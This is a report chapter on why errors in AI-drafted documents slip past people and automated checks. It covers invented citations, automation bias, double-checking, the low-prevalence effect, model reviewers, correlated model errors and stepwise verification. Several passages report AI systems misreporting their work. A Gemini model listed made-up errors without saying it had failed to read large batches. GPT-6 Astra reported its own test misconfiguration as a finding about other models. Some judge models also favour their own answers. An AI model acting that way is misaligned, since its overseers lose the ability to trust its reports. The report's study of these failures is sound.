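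The two audits give very different figures for PubMed Central, the only collection they both cover. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in just over three years. Much of the gap is probably because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a standard identifier, such as a DOI, which an invented reference may not have. Zhao and colleagues could also have counted some real works as invented because the databases don't cover them. Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, so the trend is more certain than the number of invented references.

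Smaller studies had similar findings. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of those papers from the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number of such papers at a leading computing education conference rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Papers take months to appear, so counts from early 2026 mostly reflect models that people used in 2025.

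Neither large audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference, since businesses that sell fraudulent papers also invent references. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of language models.

Faulty software can also make real references look invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its earlier finding that 17% of the citations it examined could not be resolved. Its software had joined identifiers to the text that followed them, lost the spaces in titles, and treated pieces of tables as references. In *Testing Our Foundations*, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspected cases, although the researchers set a strict standard.

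### Why peer review misses them

Peer reviewers judge a paper's methods and conclusions but are not routinely expected to check its references. Invented references also look normal. The ones Topaz and colleagues found fitted the paper's subject, followed the right format and often named real researchers. A reviewer who cannot find the cited work may assume the reference has a typing mistake, because about a quarter of the references in medical journals contain some error.

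Most affected papers have very few invented references, so spot checks will usually miss them. In the Topaz audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. The papers averaged about 50 references, so a reviewer who checked five at random in a paper with one invented reference would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv, a large preprint site, got past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained after publication. Those references had been through peer review, so a reader could reasonably assume that someone had checked them. At the time of the Topaz audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

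Software could look up every reference before review, but editors would still have to check the results. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 71 real references, and each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of them. Looking up titles also wouldn't catch citations of real papers that don't support the claim, such as the opioid letter.

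### Invented references that other papers repeat

Topaz told Columbia Nursing, without giving a count, that other papers cite some of the invented references and that some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment. Zhao and colleagues offer broader evidence from Google Scholar, which creates entries for works it finds only in other papers' reference lists. They found that a growing number of these entries matched no real publication.

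An author who searches for an invented title may therefore find an entry for it and conclude that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues' method has the same weakness. It accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, so it would have accepted an invented reference that several papers had cited.

Nobody knows how much of this repetition comes from copying. When Simkin and Roychowdhury studied misprints, an identical error was good evidence that one author had copied another. Now two authors who ask the same model about the same subject might receive the same invented title without seeing each other's work. Their papers would look like independent confirmation that the source exists.

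## Experiments on people checking machine drafts

Peer reviewers who miss invented references probably weren't looking for them. Experiments that plant errors in drafts test how well people catch errors when checking is part of the task. In a 2025 study led by Joshua Biro, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages in a simulated inbox using replies drafted by an AI system. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. By comparison, spreadsheet inspectors miss about 40% of errors.

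Doctors at work often ignore such drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. An unused draft can't pass on an error, but someone may still have spent time reading it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

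Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. In the supplier case, a credit manager who has read €4.8m in the accounts but trusts the €8.4m in the memo shows this bias. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to the first value one sees, whatever its source. A manager who forecasts next year's revenue by starting from €8.4m is anchored. But a manager with two minutes to sign, or no copy of the accounts, can miss the error without either bias. More time or a copy of the accounts would help that manager, but might do little for the one who had already read the right figure.

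The causes overlap in practice because someone in a hurry has less attention to give to checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey that explains over-reliance on machines by how people divide limited attention.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tried to separate bias from time pressure. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The main question was whether the figure was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched sides to match it 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The paper's automation bias rate of about 7% is 38 divided by 560. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate among cases where it was wrong must be higher. Time pressure did not change the 7%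 rate but made the resulting estimates worse.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

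| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists were looking at the mammograms, so lack of access to the source can't explain this result. But the gap between the columns overstates the harm, because it also includes the benefit of correct suggestions.

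Pathologists in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) resisted wrong advice far better. They worked with a real system, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, adopting the system's mistake harmed the diagnosis.

All three experiments used images. Fluent, confident prose might strengthen automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

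### Errors in longer documents

There is less evidence about professional documents. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Peer reviewers mainly judge whether a paper is worth publishing, so the low detection rate may reflect what they look for more than what they can find.

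In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a paper that their AI research system had written about its own work on proteins. Each error misrepresented the code or the research records. Eight reviewers were asked to find the errors and had an hour each. Four had the paper and the code, and together they found one planted error. The other four also had the research records and an AI agent that could search the records and answer questions. They found an average of 3.5 planted errors each.

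The first group reported 21 problems, but only one matched a planted error. Automation bias doesn't seem to explain this poor result, since they reported too many problems to have been simply trusting the paper. They had the code that could expose many of the errors but too little time to search it. The second group reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched. The study can't show whether the records or the agent explains the difference, and four people per group is a very small sample. Some of the unmatched reports may have been real faults that nobody had planted.

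In the best-known experiment in consulting, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but was just beyond what the model could do well. Consultants with the model finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, as Lijo recounts in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). Too much trust in the model could explain this result, but Lijo points out that people with little at stake in an experiment might also reasonably decide not to check much.

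Lawyers have a duty to check what they file, but *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) found no body of evidence on how often they catch a model's errors. Williams works for the New York courts and analysed their rules on AI, which rely on careful human review. To find an important precedent that the model left out, lawyers have to redo the research. Experiments on how well auditors or credit analysts catch a model's errors are also hard to find.

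### What a second checker adds

Many offices add a second reviewer to reduce the risk of missed errors. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, where a second nurse often has to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The second check is independent if that nurse works from the original order without knowing the first nurse's answer. It is primed if the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for example by saying "this is 5 ml, isn't it?"

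In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of them and an independent check for 1% (36 doses).

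Where the policy applied, double-checking was not significantly associated with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work, although it is often taken as support for them. It shows only that primed checks, which took an average of 6.4 minutes each, had no clear benefit over a single check.

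Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses. People may check more carefully when they have decided a dose needs it. But the study was observational, and the nurses who asked for a second check may also have been more careful in the first place.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single checking. If each check took as long as in the children's hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. That may be worthwhile for chemotherapy, but few offices would spend that long to prevent one error in a routine memo. The article also notes that double-checking can diffuse responsibility, since each person may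 rely on the other.

A double-check can also be far from thorough. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a proper double-check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when nurses double-checked the medicine, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but missed the mistake. A record that two people had checked the dose would have made each of these errors look safer.

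*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of this research, recommends that the second nurse start from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards. Similarly, a second reviewer would write down the revenue from the supplier's accounts before opening the memo, which should make it less likely that both reviewers will miss the same error.

### When errors become rare

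People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It was first studied in visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

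Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, with no significant change in their ability to tell a target from other objects. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The average effect was very large but is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

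The effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Office reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues note that in some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen their idea of what counts as a target. A reviewer who sees mostly clean drafts might therefore let a wrong figure through or start objecting to harmless wording.

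Better models could thus make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain, though more errors wouldn't necessarily get through. The table applies Wolfe's miss rates to 10,000 images.

| Images with a target | Number of targets | Share missed | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

At the lower rate, searchers were four times as likely to miss a target, but they missed far fewer targets in total. Reviewers also can't miss more than all of the errors, so if they now miss 40%, a new model that makes fewer than 40% as many errors will leave fewer in the documents even if nobody checks its work. But a small improvement in the model can leave more errors in the documents if it causes a large drop in checking. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5% while the share missed rises from 40% to 80%, the rate of surviving errors rises from 0.8% to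 1.2%.

Reviewers may also have good reason to check less. Lijo models checking as a search in which each additional minute has the same chance of finding a remaining error. The reviewer weighs that chance against the work the error would cause if missed. Suppose an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to repair, but causes 600 minutes of work if missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Above this threshold, the best checking time is 5 × ln(error rate / threshold) minutes.

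| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Drafts still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

In this model, a fall in the detection rate from 92% to 58% does not indicate carelessness. The better AI system saves the reviewer eight minutes per draft, but it does not make the finished documents more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold.

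The result depends on reviewers knowing the true error rate. If 10% of drafts are wrong but a reviewer believes that only 1% are, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors take up so much time later that the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. Finding out the true rate also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, an office would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors.

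Some kinds of error are much rarer than others. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people audited machine-written research papers by hand. Together, four of the papers contained one wrong number among 559 and five overstated claims among 150. A reviewer who checked the numbers first would have read hundreds of correct ones and might have paid less attention to the claims, where most of the errors were. Four papers from one project can't establish general rates, but the difference is large.

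No experiment seems to have varied the error rate in documents and measured how many errors human reviewers missed. Lijo's test used a model as the reviewer, and it also checked less when told that errors were rare. Comparing the medical trials can't settle whether the low-prevalence effect holds. The pathologists handled rare mistakes better than the radiologists handled common ones, which appears to contradict the effect, but the tasks, the people and the kinds of mistake all differed.

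Most attempts to help people find rare targets have had disappointing results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including making people search more slowly and having them work in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding test images with known answers did no better than having two people read each breast scan. An office that plants errors in its drafts to keep reviewers alert also has to remove every one of them.

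### Trials of aids for reviewers

People don't always act on what links to sources show them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit model-written text about scientific papers. The researchers had ordinary source citations for one task and, for the other, an interface that split each answer into separate claims, matched the claims to evidence, and marked unsupported claims and points the answer had left out. They trusted the model significantly less with this interface, but they didn't edit its text more heavily. Many found the screen cluttered, and they were short of time. The experiment measured how much text people changed, not how many errors they caught, so it doesn't show that the links failed to expose errors.

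Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite other experiments with better results. In one, people relied less on wrong answers when they had sources they could check, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. In another, highlighting the words a model was unsure of helped people catch errors. A third study found that such warnings reduced over-reliance but often took extra time, and didn't reliably help people judge when to trust the model.

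Highlighting can also lead people to miss errors. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions. In some answers, the facts taken from the question were highlighted. The highlights made checking faster and helped students recognise correct answers, but made them more likely to accept wrong ones. A highlighted fact can be accurate even when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

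Checking a draft against its sources involves finding the right passage. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked model answers against long documents, and often resorted to keyword searches when they had no source passage or a poor one. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave everyone the same links between a summary and its sources but varied how the sources appeared on the screen. People were more accurate and reported less effort when the documents were arranged on a two-dimensional canvas rather than in a list. The gain was clearest in tasks that involved identifying relevant documents.

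No one seems to have properly tested forcing people to recalculate figures. The nearest evidence is in *PaperAnchor* (2026), in which a person used the raw files to recalculate 122 numbers from machine-written papers. Two earlier blind audits had agreed that 13 of these numbers were wrong, but the person passed six of the 13. In three of those six cases, the person had accepted an entry in a results log as evidence, although the log was a later document and not the original record. An instruction to recalculate should therefore name the record to start from.

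Writing down an answer before seeing the draft should reduce anchoring, though trials only modestly support this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial that gave doctors the AI's opinion either before or after their own. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so answering first wasn't necessary for a benefit. Answering first also didn't prevent automation bias in *Stuck on Suggestions*, where experts gave their own estimate and then switched to a wrong one. But a written first answer leaves a record of the disagreement. If a reviewer has noted €4.8m and the memo has €8.4m, someone can ask why the reviewer changed the figure.

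All these checks use up some of the time the model saves. Lijo examined GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, and calculated that the time experts spent reviewing outputs would limit GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times even if every output were perfect. The GDPval paper put the speedup at 1.12 to 1.39 times when experts also had to redo the work that failed. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models should need less rework, but their output won't necessarily be quicker to read.

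### Experts who answer for the work

Most participants in these experiments risked nothing by missing an error, while a doctor or lawyer who misses one can harm a patient or client and face punishment. In Lijo's model, if a missed error is ten times as serious, the threshold at which checking stops being worthwhile falls to about a tenth of its previous value. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate how carefully experts check important documents. They may also overestimate it, because an experiment lasts about an hour and its participants often know they are looking for errors. An expert at work may have a queue of drafts and no particular reason to suspect the next one.

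Experience only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. The very experienced radiologists still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with one. Being responsible for patients doesn't guarantee an independent check either. The nurses whom Westbrook and colleagues observed were treating real children, and their checks were almost always primed.

Courts have punished lawyers for filing invented citations, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings that contained them, and the number has risen every year. We can't calculate a detection rate from this count because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing. Williams describes a firm where a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. The policy didn't specify how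 much checking the tool and the task required. In courts that have adopted New York's model rule, a lawyer's signature certifies that a review took place, but it doesn't show whether the review could have found the error.

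## Tests of automatic checks

Software can check every draft, including those a busy reviewer would sign without reading. A language model can review the document, a fixed rule can compare its figures or quotations with something else, or a workflow can verify each step as it happens and undo any that look wrong. Each of these can be a source check or only a consistency check, depending on what the software reads.

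### Errors that model reviewers find

The best models are very good at checking a calculation when they have all the inputs. Physicists who plan radiotherapy check one another's dose calculations because one mistake can affect every patient treated with a machine. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) gave 12 models a colleague's completed worksheets, half of them correct and half with one planted error, such as a wrong formula or a transposed digit. In a second version, the models saw only the inputs and the colleague's final result. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors in both versions and objected to at most 4% of the correct calculations. A checker that did no calculation would have caught 37% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

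Most of the planted errors were large, and none were in the inputs. A model that caught every wrong calculation would still accept the supplier's 2.4 / 8.4 = 0.29, because the division is correct even if the inputs are wrong.

Some models could do a calculation correctly and still overlook a colleague's mistake in it. In a further test, 20 worksheets left out a correction for distance, an omission that changed the result by 3% in one example. The three best models caught the omission every time. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but was one of three models that accepted 16 to 18 of the faulty worksheets. Claude Opus 5.5 applied it in all 20 of its own and accepted six of 20 wrong results. An office might do better to have such a model redo the calculation without seeing the colleague's answer, and then have software compare the two numbers.

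When errors are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calculations are wrong. A model that catches 96.7% of errors and flags 4% of correct calculations will raise about 97 true alarms and 396 false ones, so only about one alarm in five is real. Nusrat puts the share of real alarms at 9% or less for a group of weaker models given only the results. People who check the alarms and keep finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss them.

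Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the errors, and the weakest tool found 30. Another research group used the same method on papers from eight subject areas, and its best set-up found 71.6% of the errors. Both top results are above the 60% of spreadsheet errors that human inspectors find on average, though the errors were of different kinds. Models miss more errors in long documents.

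Such rates depend on how hard the researcher makes the errors to find. The models caught Litvak's first set so easily that Litvak replaced it with subtler errors, many made by deleting text. All the systems missed the same seven of the final 100 errors, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, but it produced 51 comments on each. If an expert needs two minutes to judge a comment, judging them all takes more than an hour and a half per paper. Nobody checked how many of the comments were right, and some may have identified real faults in the original papers. Litvak also relied on a model to match comments to planted errors and checked only some of the matches by hand.

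The wording of a review request can matter as much as the choice of model. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on 145 errors in manuscripts. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review and 22.2% when asked to verify the content. With the ordinary request, neither model caught any errors in which the text reversed the direction of a trend.

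Giving a model too much at once can be worse than a poor prompt. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, had Gemini 3.0 Pro look for planted errors in 60 documents. It found 50% when it received one document at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches. It listed errors that were in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel", without reporting that it had failed to process the large batches. A more plausible false finding, such as a wrong figure in the accounts, would make someone recheck them for nothing. Missed errors are a more serious problem, because a manager who sees a long list of findings may assume that the model read everything.

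### Models that miss the same errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

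This agreement makes a second model less useful as a check. Suppose two models answer the same question separately and software flags any difference. An error passes only when both give the same wrong answer. If the second model is also wrong on 30% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, 18% of the first model's errors would pass. If their wrong answers match 33% of the time, as expected by chance with three possible wrong answers, 10% would pass. A revenue figure has far more than three possible wrong values, so chance agreement would be close to zero, but two models can still take the same wrong line from the accounts.

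Litvak's results are more encouraging. Together, the general-purpose models found 91 of the 100 planted errors, 20 more than the best one alone, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, found only 57 errors by itself, but it found more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did. The most useful second checker for an office is therefore the one that finds the most errors the first one misses, which may not be the one with the best score.

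The misses were still far from independent. Litvak lists nine set-ups of general-purpose models, which each found between 36 and 71 errors. If they had missed errors independently, all nine would have missed about one error in 2,000, but they missed nine in 100. Their combined reviews also contained more than 3,200 comments, or about 320 per paper, although many must have been duplicates.

Correlated errors also distort the grades a model gives other models. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it underestimated the accuracy of more accurate models and overestimated that of less accurate ones, especially those from the same company. The overestimates arose because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. An office that uses a model to measure the error rate in its documents could therefore underestimate that rate, unless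 people check a sample against the sources.

### Preference for their own work

A model may also favour its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's medical answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Neither answer quality nor knowing which model wrote each answer explained this, so removing the names is unlikely to solve the problem.

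*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports less consistent results. DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 Fast had almost no self-preference bias, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B marked their own answers down. Models that wrote better answers were not reliably less biased judges. The two papers may disagree because they used different models and measures.

Self-preference could do more harm when a model chooses between its own draft and a person's, because the model's draft may be worse. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes tests of six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

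The studies of self-preference compared whole answers, so they don't show that a model is less likely to spot a particular wrong number in its own memo. Using another company's model should reduce self-preference, but it won't remove the errors the two models share.

### What fixed rules can prove

A fixed rule gives the same result whoever wrote the document, but it tests only one narrow property. The table applies three common rules to the supplier's accounts, which show revenue of €4.8m. Last year's revenue is assumed to be €6.2m and total assets €8.4m.

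| Rule | What a pass proves | An error it catches | An error it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling totals | The extracted figures add up | Revenue of €8.4m, when the product lines add up to €4.8m | Every revenue figure taken from last year's column |
| Exact quotation matching | The quoted words are in the accounts | "Revenue €8.4m", which the accounts don't contain | "€8.4m", quoted from the line for total assets |
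| Citation lookup | The cited document exists | A reference to accounts that the supplier never filed | The right accounts, cited for revenue of €8.4m |

A failed reconciliation shows that something is wrong but not which figure. The size of the gap sometimes gives a clue, because swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. Writing 48 instead of 84, for example, leaves a gap of 36. A pass is weaker evidence, because the wrong figures can still add up. Last year's figures add up to €6.2m and bring the debt ratio down to 0.39, just within the limit.

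An automatic check on rounded figures must either raise some false alarms or miss some errors. If the accounts round five product lines and their total to the nearest €0.1m, the sum of the rounded lines can differ from the rounded total by €0.2m without any mistake. A check that allows gaps of this size will also miss revenue recorded as €6.0m instead of €5.9m, an error that would reverse a close credit decision.

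Quotation matching has a similar problem. A strict rule will reject a correct quotation because of a line break, or because the accounts have "€4,800k" where the memo has "€4.8m". A rule that accepts near matches may also accept a sentence that is missing the word "not". Requiring the quotation to include the whole row, with its label and year, would prevent the confusion with total assets, and software could then compare the number in the row with the spreadsheet. Together, these checks come close to a full source check, though they would still pass a row from the accounts of a different company with a similar name.

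Citation lookup is the weakest of the three checks for verifying facts because it does not examine the claim. It can catch invented references, though with many false alarms. It cannot detect the misuse of a real source, such as the 1980 opioid letter.

Simple rules can also expose faults that a model misinterprets. In an experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A rule that stopped the analysis when more than a few answers were blank would have prompted someone to check the set-up first.

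Many automatic checks combine a rule with a model, and the rule's accuracy then depends on the text it receives. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) looks for discrepancies between language versions of farm machinery manuals. It compares two approaches, before and after the model received extra training. Fixed rules made the decision in the first approach.

| | Rules decide, before training | Rules decide, after training | Second approach, before | Second approach, after |
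|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 81% | 65% | 19% | 91% |
| False alarms on harmless edits | 26% | 32% | 32% | 13% |

Training improved one approach but worsened the one with rules, whose detection of weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", fell from 94% to 30%. An office that updates its model therefore has to retest the whole check, including the unchanged rules.

Two independent programs can agree on a wrong answer if they follow the same faulty specification. To check the reference answers in MedPhysBench, Nusrat had a second program written from the same specification as the first. The two agreed on all 60,000 test items to about 15 digits. Nusrat read the official report on radiation shielding only after testing the models, and found that the specification misstated one of the report's rules and left another point open. This source check revealed two problems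 that the consistency check between the programs had missed.

### Plans that fit together and plans that are right

Rules can also check a model's plan before any work begins. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) describes a system in which a model chooses steps from a fixed list, such as reading a file, filtering rows or exporting a table, and supplies their settings. Software then applies seven tests, which check, among other things, that each step exists, receives the right kind of data and has all its required settings. If the plan passes, ordinary software turns it into a program and runs it without calling the model again.

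These tests can show that the steps fit together (structural correctness), but not that they do what the user wanted (semantic correctness). For the supplier, they would reject a plan that sent a database to a step that needs a table, but accept one that divided debt by last year's revenue.

An early version of PlanCompiler made the sort order optional. When a task asked for descending order and the plan omitted it, the program sorted the rows in ascending order, and the output passed because the file had the right columns. Harikumar made the sort order compulsory and added a test of it. But the structural check still confirms only that the plan contains an order, so a plan with the wrong order would pass that check.

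PlanCompiler completed 278 of 300 data-processing tasks (93%). GPT-4.1 completed 202 (67%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 187 (62%) when they wrote their own programs. PlanCompiler used a smaller model and cost $0.36 in total, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude. It averaged 9.4 seconds per task, slower than GPT-4.1 at 5.1 seconds but faster than Claude at 16.2.

The comparison favours PlanCompiler, because Harikumar designed the tasks around its list of steps. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from naming a column of counts something like "frequency" when the test required "count", the name that PlanCompiler's counting step always produces. Many users wouldn't call that an error. If these tasks counted as successes, along with the 13 that PlanCompiler failed for much the same reason, PlanCompiler would score about 97% and GPT-4.1 about 82%, and the gap would shrink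 from 25 points to 15.

PlanCompiler failed 22 tasks. The structural check stopped nine of them before they ran, so a user would know at once that something was wrong. The other 13 passed the check, ran without an error message and produced the wrong output. In those cases the model had put the counting into a database query, and the software didn't examine the query's content.

### Checking each step and going back

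A plan made in advance can't account for how the document changes during the work. Zhang, Ye and colleagues built AutoDW, which plans and checks operations on Word documents one at a time (*Automating Complex Document Workflows via Stepwise and Rollback-Enabled Operation Orchestration*).

When AutoDW receives an instruction, such as adding a table with three headings, a model first writes a smaller instruction for the next operation only. A small classifier narrows the list of available commands, and the model picks one and fills in its details. The software runs the command and compares the document before and after. Another model call then judges whether the change matches the smaller instruction and gives a confidence score. If it rejects the change with high confidence, AutoDW goes back and tries the same command with different details. If that fails too, it tries a different command.

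Zhang and colleagues tested AutoDW on 250 sessions averaging about seven instructions each. Hybrid, the strongest of the three rival methods, planned all the commands for an instruction in advance and couldn't recover from errors.

| Method | Single instructions completed | Whole sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching instructions to commands by similarity | 13.8% | 4.4% |
| Model chooses all commands at once | 39.9% | 25.2% |
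| Hybrid | 64.5% | 35.2% |
| AutoDW without going back | 71.8% | 35.6% |
| AutoDW, changing only the details | 76.8% | 43.6% |
| AutoDW in full | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| AutoDW with a second round of attempts | 91.4% | 64.8% |

Most of the improvement came from going back. Without it, planning one step at a time completed hardly any more sessions than Hybrid. The full version used 27% more tokens per session than Hybrid, and a second round of attempts added little. More sessions succeeded than the series rule would predict. Under that rule, seven instructions that each have a 90.3% chance of success would all succeed only about half the time. As in the document-editing experiments, the failures were probably concentrated in the harder sessions.

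The test used models from 2025. A model graded the final documents, and its grades closely matched people's on a sample. Checking and retrying together improved the work, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the checking model was right, and their results don't show how many wrong changes passed the check.

The check could miss at least two kinds of error. If the first model misunderstands the user, the smaller instruction will be wrong, and a command that follows it will still look correct. And if the instruction is to put revenue of €8.4m in a table, the check will confirm that €8.4m is there even if the figure is wrong. The re-check of customer records in the earlier experiment avoided the first problem by going back to the user's original request, but avoiding the second would require checking the figure against the accounts.

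### Approvals and what they record

AutoDW also accepts some changes that have not passed its checks. It keeps a change when the checking model's verdict is uncertain, and when the last attempt fails, it keeps the result and moves on. This is a reasonable way to finish a formatting job, but a reader who knows only that the system verifies every step will trust these changes, and any errors in them, as much as the rest.

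A log could prevent this by recording whether each change passed, was kept because the checker was unsure, or was kept after every attempt had failed. Someone short of time could then check the last two groups first. For the supplier's ratio, the note "recalculated from the spreadsheet; accounts not opened" is more useful than "verified" because it shows what was and wasn't checked.

Such a note has to be kept at the next hand-off, but it is often lost when the hand-off is written in prose. A structured hand-off passes data in named fields. A record for the supplier's revenue could hold its value, currency, year, page number, the exact row from the accounts and the checks already done. The ratio's record would point to the records for revenue and debt, so when someone corrects the revenue, software can mark the ratio and any sentence that depends on it as out of date. If the hand-off contained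 only the phrase "comfortably within policy", a person would have to work out which figures it came from.

Some evidence supports passing data this way. The labels in LaunderBench kept most weak claims from being presented as established. Names that changed between steps caused about 8% of GPT-4.1's failures in Harikumar's test, and PlanCompiler's fixed connections prevent that mistake. But a field can hold a wrong value as easily as a sentence can, and neither result isolates the effect of structure on factual errors.

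A tidy record may even make the wrong value more convincing, much as the wrong labels in LaunderBench did. If the same model writes both the revenue figure and the note that someone has checked it against the accounts, the note adds no evidence. Software should write the note instead, and only after it has found the quoted row in the accounts and matched the number.

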